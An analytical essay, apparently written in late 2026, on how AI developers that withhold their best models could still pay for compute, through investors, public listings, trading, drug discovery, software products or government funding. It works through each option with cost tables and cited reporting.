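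Weaker demand for AI could bring rents down fastest, because it would not require new factories. It would help a developer that had few contracts and wanted chips for research. But a developer with 5 gigawatts contracted at $12 billion per gigawatt a year would still owe $60 billion a year if the market price fell to $8 billion. If its revenue also fell, to $20 billion per gigawatt, it would have to sell 60% of its compute to pay that bill, while customers wanted less.

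## Whether investors would fund a developer that does not sell its best models

Anthropic's reserves would cover its costs for just under two years without sales. A developer that wanted to go without revenue for longer would need investors to cover its costs. Investors sometimes pay for AI research that has no customers, but so far only on a small scale.

### Start-ups that raise money without products

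Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing before it has built superintelligence, has raised about $8 billion since 2024 and has a staff of around 50. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* compares it with five other young companies trying to build very advanced AI:

| Company | Money raised | Compute forecast for end of 2028 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8bn | 0.29 GW | No product, by design |
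| Reflection AI | About $4.6bn | 0.12 GW | Released its first open-weight model in October 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | Over $2bn | 0.9 GW | Sells products and has released a mid-ranking model |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1bn | 0.16 GW | No product yet |
| AMI Labs | About $1bn | 0.03 GW | Researching alternatives to language models |
| Discovery Loop | First round not closed | 0.21 GW | Founded in August 2026 to automate research |

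The compute figures are FutureSearch's median forecasts, and the ranges are wide. The range for Safe Superintelligence is 0.06 to 1.09 gigawatts. OpenAI and Anthropic were each likely to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

These sums are small next to a leading developer's costs. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, more than Safe Superintelligence has ever raised. At $12 billion per gigawatt per year, $8 billion would rent two thirds of a gigawatt for a year. Reflection rents its compute from SpaceX for $150 million a month, so the money it has raised would cover about two and a half years of rent if it spent nothing on anything else. Thinking Machines has a deal with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt from early 2027. Renting a gigawatt for a year would cost about six times the $2 billion it is known to have raised.

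Nvidia supplied $5 billion of the $8 billion that Safe Superintelligence raised in July 2026, and gave the company priority access to its next generation of chips. Nvidia's investment is the circular financing described earlier, so the roughly $3 billion from other investors is a better measure of how much a famous founder can raise without a product.

FutureSearch argues that people who fund these start-ups cannot believe that AI will soon automate AI research, because OpenAI or Anthropic would then reach superintelligence first. If so, their investments are weak evidence that investors would back a leading developer's secret research. But an investor could expect Anthropic to win and still buy a small stake in Safe Superintelligence in case it doesn't. That reasoning can justify investing a few billion dollars, but it works much less well for the hundreds of billions a leading developer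 would need.

### How long a very large round would last

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a forum essay from May 2026, guesses that unprofitable developers have about one more funding round left. It suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic could perhaps raise $250 billion to $500 billion, but describes $1 trillion or more as very unlikely.

A developer with 5 gigawatts of compute pays $60 billion a year at $12 billion per gigawatt, so a round of that size would cover its compute for four to eight years. The money would run out much sooner if the developer kept growing. In the table below, a growing developer triples its compute to 15 gigawatts at once and triples it again to 45 a year later. A developer that sells older models uses 40% of its compute for customers and earns $25 billion per gigawatt, half the base-case revenue.

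| Plan | Compute bill left for investors, first three years | $250bn lasts | $500bn lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales, no growth | $60bn, $60bn, $60bn | 4.2 years | 8.3 years |
| No sales, compute triples every year | $180bn, $540bn, $1,620bn | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Sells older models, no growth | $10bn, $10bn, $10bn | 25 years | 50 years |
| Sells older models, compute triples every year | $30bn, $90bn, $270bn | 2.5 years | 3.1 years |

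Investors could therefore support a developer for much longer if it withholds only its best model than if it sells nothing. But in the last row, customers would have to use 18 gigawatts of weaker models by the second year, nine times as much as the developer sold before it started growing. The developer might not find enough buyers if competitors offered better models.

Even the lower figure would be about three times the largest stock market listing in history, Anthropic's in November 2026. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, CBS News reports. A reader of the May essay replied that developers could keep raising large sums by going public, because so many investors want to own AI shares. Anthropic's listing supports the point about demand, but the company had fast-growing sales to show investors.

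Each time a developer sells new shares, its existing shareholders also own a smaller part of the company. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed. At that value, raising $250 billion would mean selling a sixth of the company, and raising $500 billion would mean selling a third. A developer that tripled its compute every year without sales would need $1.62 trillion in the third year alone, more than Anthropic's entire value at listing. It could keep raising enough money from investors only if its value rose about as fast as its compute bill.

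### What investors and lenders want to see

Investors rarely commit such sums all at once. Epoch AI argues that they prefer to pay for one expansion, wait for the resulting products to earn a return, and then decide on the next. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

Each step also takes longer than the last. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and selling what it produces. It expected these delays to slow the growth of compute soon. OpenAI's compute was then growing about 2.2-fold a year, and the leading developers' compute has since grown faster, at about threefold a year. This faster growth is evidence against an early slowdown, but rising sales repeatedly reassured investors during those years, and a developer that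 withheld its best model would have no sales of that model to show them.

A developer that does not sell its best models could offer investors evidence other than sales. Large private investors could try the model under a confidentiality agreement, and the developer could publish benchmark scores or scientific results. Epoch AI suggests that future benchmarks may measure economic value better. Outside evaluators could also confirm what a model can do. According to Patience (2026), in the newsletter *Patience on AI*, Anthropic has begun giving evaluators access to its internal systems, although their task is to report on its safety practices.

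This evidence does not show how the developer will make money, and it cannot show how large the developer's lead is if its competitors also have secret models. Customers provide evidence of both when they pay for one model over another.

Lenders are harder to persuade than shareholders. A shareholder may earn many times the original investment, while a lender receives only interest and so cares mainly about whether the borrower can repay. Patience compares two cases from October 2026. The cloud company Lambda borrowed $1 billion to buy chips, and the loan received an investment-grade rating. Firmus, a data-centre operator with $51 million in yearly revenue, abandoned a listing that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. Patience attributes the difference to whether the company had a customer that could clearly afford to pay.

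Borrowing can be expensive even for a company with such customers. The cloud company CoreWeave's contracts are mostly with the largest technology companies, but fears of higher interest rates pushed the yield on some of its bonds above 15%. In one day, the yearly cost of insuring its debt rose from about 6% of the amount insured to more than 10%.

For many data centres, lenders count on an AI developer to pay the rent. If that developer gave up most of its sales, lenders would have to reconsider whether it could pay, and they might stop financing the cloud companies that build for it. The effect could spread further. Patience notes that shares in chip and cloud companies fell when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was closer to $50 billion than the widely reported $70 billion.

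### Paying for a share of the result

Investors who expect automated research soon might see things differently. Anthropic predicts in its prospectus that AI will change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did (quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026), and an investor who believes this may care little about one year's sales. Epoch AI mentions an economic model, GATE, in which the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, though Epoch AI calls that prediction dubious.

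Suppose success would make a developer worth $20 trillion in five years, while failure would leave it worth nothing. An investor who wants a 20% annual return would value certain success at about $8 trillion today, so a 19% chance of success would justify a value of $1.5 trillion even if the developer had no customers. An investor who wants 30% a year would need a 28% chance to justify the same value.

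At those odds, someone might fund a developer that has no sales, but a developer that already has sales would need a further reason to give them up. For shareholders to gain from closing a customer business worth $1 trillion, the closure would have to raise the developer's chance of success by more than about 12 percentage points. In the base case, dropping all customers adds at most a third to research compute this year and leaves less money for chips next year. That seems unlikely to raise the chance of success by so much.

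Withholding only the best model is easier to justify. If this reduced the value of the business by $250 billion, it would need to raise the chance of success by only about 3 percentage points to be worthwhile. A longer lead over competitors might do that. So investors who believe strongly in automated research have a reason to accept some lost revenue, but they would usually still want the developer to sell something.

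Shareholders' patience would also depend on other investors. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends, so its shareholders can profit only if someone later pays more for their shares. If investors lost confidence in automated research before it produced returns, a developer without sales could become unable to raise the money it still needed.

### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's delay

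Anthropic sold shares in its IPO for $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from the $965 billion that private investors had agreed on in May (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The shares began trading on 19 November and closed at just over $97, even though US share indexes hit seven-month lows that day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

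At the offer price, investors paid about $18.50 for each dollar of Anthropic's annualised revenue, so they were clearly paying for future growth. But the price does not show whether they expected that growth to come from automated research or from more customers, because the company had promised both.

Revenue affected what investors would pay. Bankers had suggested valuing Anthropic at $2 trillion. According to Patience, some investors said $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion was more realistic after the company reported slower growth in October. The offering valued it at about that level. Patience was more concerned that two customers had supplied around a fifth of revenue in the first half of the year.

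OpenAI has found it harder to raise money. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff it would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). His stated concern was safety (The National, 2026, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*).

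OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. It had hoped to raise $30 billion privately before then, at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, so it lowered its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports.

The lower value is still 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue, a higher multiple than Anthropic's, so some investors will evidently pay a great deal for OpenAI's future. But Anthropic, with more revenue and much smaller losses, raised four times as much as OpenAI was seeking. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic sold to the public and OpenAI to private investors, who are fewer, but it suggests that a developer with weak finances cannot count on investors' belief in AI to raise a large round.

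### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic's prospectus presents automated research as part of what investors are buying. It says that the company's models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also says that Anthropic's success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and warns that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, expects pressure from public investors to worsen this conflict.

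So shareholders have had some warning that safety could reduce revenue. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and he takes it to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. An investor who accepted that reading would not expect Anthropic to be alone in withholding its best models for long.

According to Anthropic's prospectus, if the company failed to meet certain obligations, it could also default on other agreements and lose access to essential resources (reported in Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). A board that gave up too much revenue could therefore lose the compute it was trying to save for research.

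### What a board can do without shareholders' approval

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

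This status gives the board a legal reason to withhold a dangerous model even if shareholders never recover the lost revenue. It matters less when a developer withholds a model to speed up its research, because directors of an ordinary company can also give up sales now if they expect larger profits later. The status can also be a reason to release a model. If a model could help doctors treat patients, the directors would have to consider the people who would benefit from its release.

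Anthropic's directors have more direct protection because the founders and an independent trust decide who sits on the board. The shares held by Anthropic's large business partners mostly carry no vote, and Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Public shareholders therefore could not replace the board to make Anthropic sell a withheld model.

Investors could sell their shares if a developer stopped selling its best models. At the offer price, $10 billion of yearly revenue corresponded to about $185 billion of Anthropic's value. If Anthropic gave up that much revenue and investors saw no benefit in it, its value might fall by a similar amount. The fall could be smaller if they believed its research would bring faster growth later.

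A lower share price would not take cash from Anthropic, but Anthropic would have to sell more of the company to raise the same amount. Raising $80 billion would require selling about 5% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and about 11% at half that valuation. Staff paid partly in shares would also lose money, and some might leave for competitors.

Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that this pressure would force Anthropic to choose between its plans for innovation and its financial results, and that the company would make Claude Code cheaper to run before making it more capable. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public benefit status. Any such discount did not stop the price from rising above the planned range.

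Other investors want more caution. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees pension money, asked Anthropic in October to delay its listing over safety and security concerns (AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026)). He also objected to the company's governance and pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Anthropic went ahead with the listing about five weeks later. Some shareholders might therefore support a board that withheld a model for safety reasons, though Levine's request does not show how much revenue they would give up.

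### Developers with rich parent companies

Google, Meta and SpaceX can fund a secret model with money from their other businesses, so they do not have to persuade new investors that it is worth the cost. Their shareholders see AI spending as one expense of a much larger company.

Meta is already close to funding frontier AI development without revenue from its models. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which Patience ranks with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three days later it gave away the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open. According to Patience, Meta was earning nothing directly from either. Muse Wonder is for sale in principle, but Meta has no sales force for business customers, and many of them may find the free model good enough. If Meta withheld its next model, it would lose little income from customers, and its advertising business could still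 use the model to choose posts and advertisements.

Google would give up more, because its cloud customers pay for AI. But The State of AI cites reports that Google owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, a competitor, and that stake is worth about $210 billion at the offer price. If Google withheld its best model and some of its customers moved to Anthropic, Google would recover a small part of the loss through those shares and the compute it rents to Anthropic.

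SpaceX can support xAI by renting compute to other developers. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, and Google and Reflection together pay almost $13 billion. If half of this remained after SpaceX paid for the rented chips, it could fund about 2 gigawatts of research at $12 billion per gigawatt without selling any Grok subscriptions. But much of that money comes from Anthropic's customers. If Anthropic lost them or ended its leases, xAI would lose funding.

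Even a research division with a rich parent company has to argue for funding again each time the company plans new data centres, much as an independent developer has to convince outside investors.

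## Earning money from what models produce instead of from access to them

A developer would depend less on investors' patience if it could earn money from its best model without giving customers access to it. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* suggests that developers will start their own companies, or partner with outside firms, and use withheld models to trade securities, discover drugs or write software.

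### What the developer would sell

A developer can withhold a model and still sell finished products built on it, such as a coding agent or legal assistant. Customers cannot use the model for anything they like, as they could through a programming interface. The model still runs whenever someone uses the product, so the developer needs chips for its customers and the break-even calculation still applies. If the product earned $70 billion per gigawatt instead of $50 billion, the break-even share would fall from 24% to 17%.

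A model produces a drug candidate or a complete accounting program once, and the buyer can then use it without the model. A developer that sold enough such outputs could pay for its compute while using nearly all its chips for research.

Trading requires no customers. The developer would profit from differences between the prices at which it buys and sells, and nobody outside the company would see the model's work. A developer supported by trading profits would not depend on outside revenue, unlike one that sells products or outputs instead of model access.

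### Why exclusive use can be worth more

According to the May 2026 essay, as more firms share a trading advantage, the total gain shrinks and each firm gets a smaller part of it. A developer that trades for itself also keeps the part of the gain that would otherwise go to the trading firm renting its model.

An example shows why the total shrinks. Suppose a model calculates that a share is worth $1 more than its price. Every million shares that traders buy raises the price by 10 cents, and all buyers pay the final price. If only one trader knows what the share is worth, that trader profits most by buying 5 million shares, which raises the price by 50 cents and earns $2.5 million. If two traders know, each buys about 3.3 million shares. Together they raise the price by 67 cents and make $2.2 million.

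| Traders who know | Total profit | Profit for each | Total profit under the essay's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50m | $2.50m | $2.50m |
| 2 | $2.22m | $1.11m | $1.25m |
| 5 | $1.39m | $0.28m | $0.50m |
| 10 | $0.83m | $0.08m | $0.25m |

The essay assumes a steeper fall, with the total inversely proportional to the number of firms, but gives no evidence for this. Either way, a single user earns the most. If ten firms rented the model, the developer would collect only a third of what it could earn by trading alone, even if it could charge each firm its whole profit.

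This is a reason to have only one user, but that user need not be the developer. The developer could auction exclusive access to the model among trading firms that already have the capital, market data and exchange connections, and competition between bidders would give the developer much of the gain.

The argument applies to few other uses of AI. A hospital that uses a model to write discharge letters benefits just as much if another hospital does the same, so the developer earns more by selling to both.

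### Whether trading could pay for the chips

The essay puts the trading industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year and says some firms make as much as $50 billion. The $50 billion figure is too high for 2025. Jane Street set a Wall Street record that year with $39.6 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026).

The first figure depends on which firms count as the industry. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) reports revenue of $114 billion in 2025 for specialist trading firms and $260.7 billion for banks' trading businesses. The essay's estimate is therefore too high for the specialists and too low for the whole industry. The base-case developer would need these shares to cover its $60 billion compute bill:

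| Market | Yearly revenue | A quarter of it | Share needed for $60bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist trading firms | $114bn | $29bn | 52% |
| The essay's estimate | $200bn | $50bn | 30% |
| Banks' trading businesses | $261bn | $65bn | 23% |
| Specialists and banks together | $375bn | $94bn | 16% |

A quarter of the essay's $200 billion is $50 billion, which is $10 billion less than the developer would need. A quarter of the whole industry's revenue would be enough, but a better model would not easily win the banks' part. Banks earn much of their trading revenue by arranging complex trades for clients. Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026), the research firm behind these figures, says specialists would need large investments, global infrastructure and a different culture to enter that business. Long relationships also protect the banks, since companies that want to hedge currency risk often turn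 to their bank first, according to The TRADE's *NBLPs knock on the door, banks still own the house*.

The specialists' $114 billion is therefore the more realistic market, and the developer would need more than half of it before paying for staff or taxes. Firms made $84.3 billion of that by trading and investing their own money, but this figure includes gains in the value of their stakes in private companies, which did not come from trading. The other $30.2 billion came from market-making, in which a firm continuously offers to buy and sell.

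Trading revenue was even higher in early 2026. Hedgeweek reports that Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River together made about $27 billion in the first quarter. The developer would need $15 billion a quarter, more than half of what those three earned in an unusually volatile market. Crisil Coalition Greenwich questions whether such returns will last, and the developer would owe the same rent if calmer markets reduced its trading revenue.

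Trading could more easily fund a small developer. The compute that FutureSearch forecasts for Safe Superintelligence at the end of 2028 would cost about $3.5 billion a year, or 3% of the specialists' 2025 revenue. The May essay mentions rumours that the company already trades. When asked for a source, the essay's author linked to a social media post and said the rumour was common, which does not establish that it is true.

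### How long drugs take to earn money

Anthropic has moved into drug discovery partly through acquisitions. In April 2026 it bought the biotech start-up Coefficient Bio for roughly $400 million, according to Muppidi and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*. The start-up's team joined a group that makes tools for the biotech industry, so Anthropic bought it at least partly to sell more to customers. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that by September Anthropic had built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area.

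Anthropic has also bought Mithril Medicine, whose only employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. He used Anthropic's model Claude to coordinate work with 11 outside laboratories. In under 18 months, Mithril took a treatment for a rare childhood muscular dystrophy from an idea to early positive results in mice. Human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*.

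AI can shorten the design stage of drug development more easily than the later stages. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude was at least as good as leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. But Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, has said that AI cannot shorten clinical trials, according to Dataconomy. He told Tech Brew in 2025 that the first AI-designed drugs were only entering early trials and that it was too soon to judge them.

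Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, is more optimistic. He thinks AI could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. Even at seven years, a developer that started in 2027 would not sell its first drug until 2034, by which time it would have paid $420 billion for 5 gigawatts of compute.

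An AI developer would also need many successful drugs. Drug companies usually call a drug with sales of $1 billion a year a blockbuster. To take in $60 billion a year, before the costs of making and selling the drugs, it would need 60 blockbusters on the market at once. At a 16% success rate, it would have to develop about 375 candidates to get 60 drugs, and at 8% it would need 750.

A developer could earn money sooner by licensing drug candidates to companies that run the trials. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* reports that Eli Lilly agreed to pay up to $2.75 billion to expand its work with Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs. A developer would need about 22 such deals every year, each paying the maximum, to cover its compute bill. Buyers usually pay much of the money only if the drugs later succeed.

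The Decoder reports that Anthropic's own drug programmes focus on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and that Anthropic also expects the experience to help it build better tools for the industry. Focusing on these diseases limits competition with customers such as Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warns that drugmakers may still come to see Anthropic as a threat. Pursuing the most profitable drugs would put more of Anthropic's existing revenue at risk.

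For several years, Anthropic is likely to earn more from drug companies than from its own drugs. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) says that Anthropic is working with six organisations that develop medicines and plans to expand this work. One of them, Enveda, used Claude to check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. The paper reports that human review time fell from more than 25 hours to less than three, and that Claude found all 11 problems human reviewers had found and seven they had missed. Enveda can benefit from this immediately, while Anthropic's own drugs still face years of trials.

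The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* nevertheless presented cures as part of the company's plan for growth and profit. Drugs have one financial advantage over trading in financial markets, because a patent can protect a drug's revenue for years after competitors' models have caught up.

### Software earns money sooner

A developer can release software within months, and its own engineers can test it. Anthropic launched its coding product, Claude Code, in February 2025. A year later, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together held more than 70% of it, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Cursor was also one of Anthropic's best customers.

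In February 2026 Anthropic added tools for legal and financial work, and shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised services to those professions, fell sharply. According to Brookings, investors probably overreacted, because most law and financial firms will still want an outside supplier to check software that does important work. OpenAI has also moved into business software with Codex, a coding product, and Frontier, a platform for building and supervising AI agents.

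Software is the only one of these businesses that has earned a developer enough to pay for 5 gigawatts. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in October, more than the $60 billion that 5 gigawatts costs, and coding accounts for much of its growth. But Anthropic was also selling access to its models, so its revenue does not show what it could earn from products alone.

Complete programs would free more chips than AI products do, because they can run on ordinary servers without the model, but they are easier to copy. A commenter on the May essay pointed out that if open models are only 12 months behind, everyone else will soon be able to build whatever a developer can build now. By then the developer would need another advantage, such as customers who have stored years of data in its program. It would also need staff to sell the program and support its users.

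Another commenter expected developers to start with software companies anyway, because the developers' executives already understand software but would have to learn how clinical trials work. The commenter recalled that IBM's shares fell sharply in February when Anthropic hinted that it might translate business programs from COBOL, a decades-old programming language, into newer languages.

### When to sell models and when to sell products

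In July 2026 Big Technology argued that developers should sell model access if they have a long lead and products if they do not. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a narrow lead at the time, could use models they kept to themselves to build products that competitors could not match with older models. Big Technology thinks established software companies would be vulnerable because their products are ageing and their organisations are inflexible.

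But if competitors are six months behind, a developer has only about six months to build its product, sell it and make customers reluctant to switch. A longer lead would give it more time, but by Big Technology's own argument, the developer would then earn more by selling access.

The developer would also lose much of its access revenue, which would especially concern companies preparing to list their shares. If businesses that pay by usage still supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in October, as they did in the first half of the year, up to $65 billion of its $81 billion in annualised revenue was at risk. The loss would probably be smaller, because some of these businesses may be paying for products such as Claude Code, and others might accept an older model.

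Sam Altman rejected keeping the best AI for OpenAI's own use. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview that week. "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." OpenAI briefly delayed Astra the following month for safety reasons, which is consistent with his statement. But the statement does not bind OpenAI, which could change course if its finances or its lead change.

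### Competing with customers

Developers already reserve the right to refuse some customers. Brookings reports that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product or service. The terms it quotes from Google and OpenAI forbid only the development of competing models. Under Anthropic's terms, each new product it launches could put some existing customers in breach. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor to speed up its own development.

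Such refusals do little harm to customers who can switch. Brookings judged the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic equally capable for coding in early 2026, and noted that many start-ups used Chinese open-weight models. A customer that Anthropic cut off could therefore build its product on another model, and Anthropic would lose the revenue without eliminating the competitor. Refusing access would hurt competitors much more if the withheld model were far better than anything else on sale.

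A large lead could also attract antitrust scrutiny, but US law gives excluded customers little protection. Brookings explains that even a company with monopoly power is often allowed to refuse to deal with competitors. It supports a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, to ban unreasonable discrimination between similar customers while still letting developers sell their own applications. Brookings thinks that this would require a new law and that Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. In the United States, a developer that kept its best model for its own products would therefore face more risk from losing customers than from antitrust lawsuits.

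A commenter on the May essay raised a more basic objection. The owner of a shopping centre usually rents space to shops instead of running them, and the commenter asked why an AI developer should be different. Shopkeepers know their trade and bear the losses if a shop fails, while the landlord collects rent from all of them. The commenter allowed that AI might differ if a developer could copy any advantage held by the businesses renting its model.

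Suppose ten law firms each gain $100 million a year from a model and pay its developer $30 million for it, so the developer earns $300 million. If the developer opens its own law firm and uses the model equally well, it gains $100 million. But if all ten customers leave in response, it ends up $200 million a year worse off. Opening the firm is worthwhile only if most customers stay, or if exclusive use of a better model lets the developer take over several competitors' work.

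The same commenter asked how much would have to change before a developer could gain more from other businesses than from developing AI. Running a law firm or a drug company takes staff, money and sometimes chips that the developer could use for research. The more valuable automated research becomes, the more a developer gives up by diverting these resources from it. In-house businesses would therefore suit a developer better if AI progress slowed and further research was expected to yield less.

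## Government contracts and state funding in place of customers

A government can pay for technology it considers vital to national security even if the technology never makes a profit. A developer funded by a government might give up its customers without persuading investors or starting businesses of its own. The US government already buys AI services, but its 2025 contracts with leading developers would have paid for only a few days of compute.

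### What the US government buys

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon awards contracts to xAI, Google and OpenAI*. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI's contract was for prototypes for both combat and office work, and that the work was expected to be completed in July 2026.

The base-case developer pays $60 billion a year for 5 gigawatts of compute, so a $200 million contract would cover about 29 hours of compute. All four contracts together would cover less than five days. The developer would need about 300 such contracts every year to replace its customers.

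Civilian agencies can pay even less. xAI agreed to sell federal agencies access to its Grok model for a total of 42 cents per user over 18 months, according to Sacra's *xAI Gains Pentagon Inclusion Signal*. If three million people used it, xAI would receive $1.26 million. At that price, xAI is presumably trying to win users rather than pay for chips.

The Pentagon has expanded its use of AI since then. In August 2026 it added Grok and ChatGPT to a department-wide portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). But to cover a tenth of the base-case bill, the Pentagon would have to pay one developer $6 billion a year, 30 times the 2025 maximum.

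### Other ways a state could pay

A state could also fund research, guarantee loans, buy shares, provide land and power, or take over development. The examples below show how much each would contribute to a $60 billion compute bill:

| Form of support | Example | Effect on the developer's finances |
|---|---|---|
| Buying services | $10bn a year of model use | Pays a sixth of the bill, but uses 0.2 GW at base-case revenue |
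| Research contract | $10bn a year | Pays a sixth of the bill, but the state chooses some of the research |
| Loan guarantee | Interest on $100bn of debt falls from 10% to 5% | Saves $5bn a year, but the developer still has to repay the debt |
| Equity stake | 4% of a company worth $1.5 trillion | Pays the whole bill once |
| Land and power | Free gas-fired power plants for 5 GW | Saves about $5bn once |
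| National project | The state takes over development | Pays the whole bill every year |

A developer that sells AI services to a government needs chips to serve it, just as it would for any other customer. If the government instead provides research funding or buys equity, the developer can keep more chips for its own research, though the government may want a say in how the developer uses them.

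With a loan guarantee, the state promises to repay lenders if the developer cannot. This costs the state nothing unless the developer defaults, so it may be the easiest form of support for politicians to approve. It could also reassure lenders who finance data centres for a developer with few sales. But a developer without customers would still have no income to repay them, so the state might end up paying the whole debt.

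The US government has bought shares in a technology company before. In August 2025, Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion, using grants already awarded to Intel. That amount would pay the base-case compute bill for less than two months.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an essay for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that gas-fired plants for a 7.4-gigawatt data centre would cost about $8 billion, far less than its chips. A government could help more by saving time. Large power plants have usually taken around five years to build, and the Defense Production Act lets the US government move a project's equipment orders ahead of other buyers'.

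Foreign governments can invest through sovereign wealth funds, which manage a state's savings. In January 2025, OpenAI named MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, as one of the first shareholders in its Stargate data-centre venture. A fund that wants only a financial return would be as reluctant as other investors to support a developer without sales, but it might accept a lower return if its government also wants data centres or access to the best models at home. Those aims could conflict with US policy. Gertz and Kilcrease expect Washington to try to keep most advanced compute in the United States while encouraging other countries to build on American technology.

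China's government has announced larger sums. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) puts the government's planned investment in AI infrastructure at about $250 billion. That figure is adjusted for China's lower prices, so it overstates how many imported chips the money could buy. If China spent it over five years, it would be $50 billion a year for the whole country, less than the base-case developer's compute bill.

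### What a state could afford

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme show how much the US government has been willing to spend on a single technology. Each cost about 0.4% of US economic output in its most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Federal spending on energy research peaked at only 0.1%, after the oil crises of the 1970s.

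The US economy was producing $32.5 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*. It then grew at an annual rate of 6.2%, before adjusting for inflation, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That puts third-quarter output at about $33 trillion a year, which gives these comparisons:

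| Yearly spending | Share of US output | In today's economy | Compute at $12bn per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal energy research at its peak | 0.1% | $33bn | 2.8 GW |
| Base-case developer | 0.18% | $60bn | 5 GW |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak | 0.4% | $132bn | 11 GW |
| Base-case developer after tripling its compute | 0.55% | $180bn | 15 GW |
| All of NASA at Apollo's peak | 0.8% | $264bn | 22 GW |
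| Base-case developer after tripling it again | 1.6% | $540bn | 45 GW |

The NASA share is Berg and Ho's estimate. The Congressional Research Service's figures imply about 0.6%, because Apollo received $3 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966.

The United States could therefore afford a developer that stayed at 5 gigawatts, which would take less than half the Manhattan Project's peak share. A developer that tripled its compute every year would be much harder to support, because after two years it would need about four times the Manhattan Project's peak share. If a chip shortage raised rents to $25 billion per gigawatt, even $132 billion a year would pay for only about 5 gigawatts.

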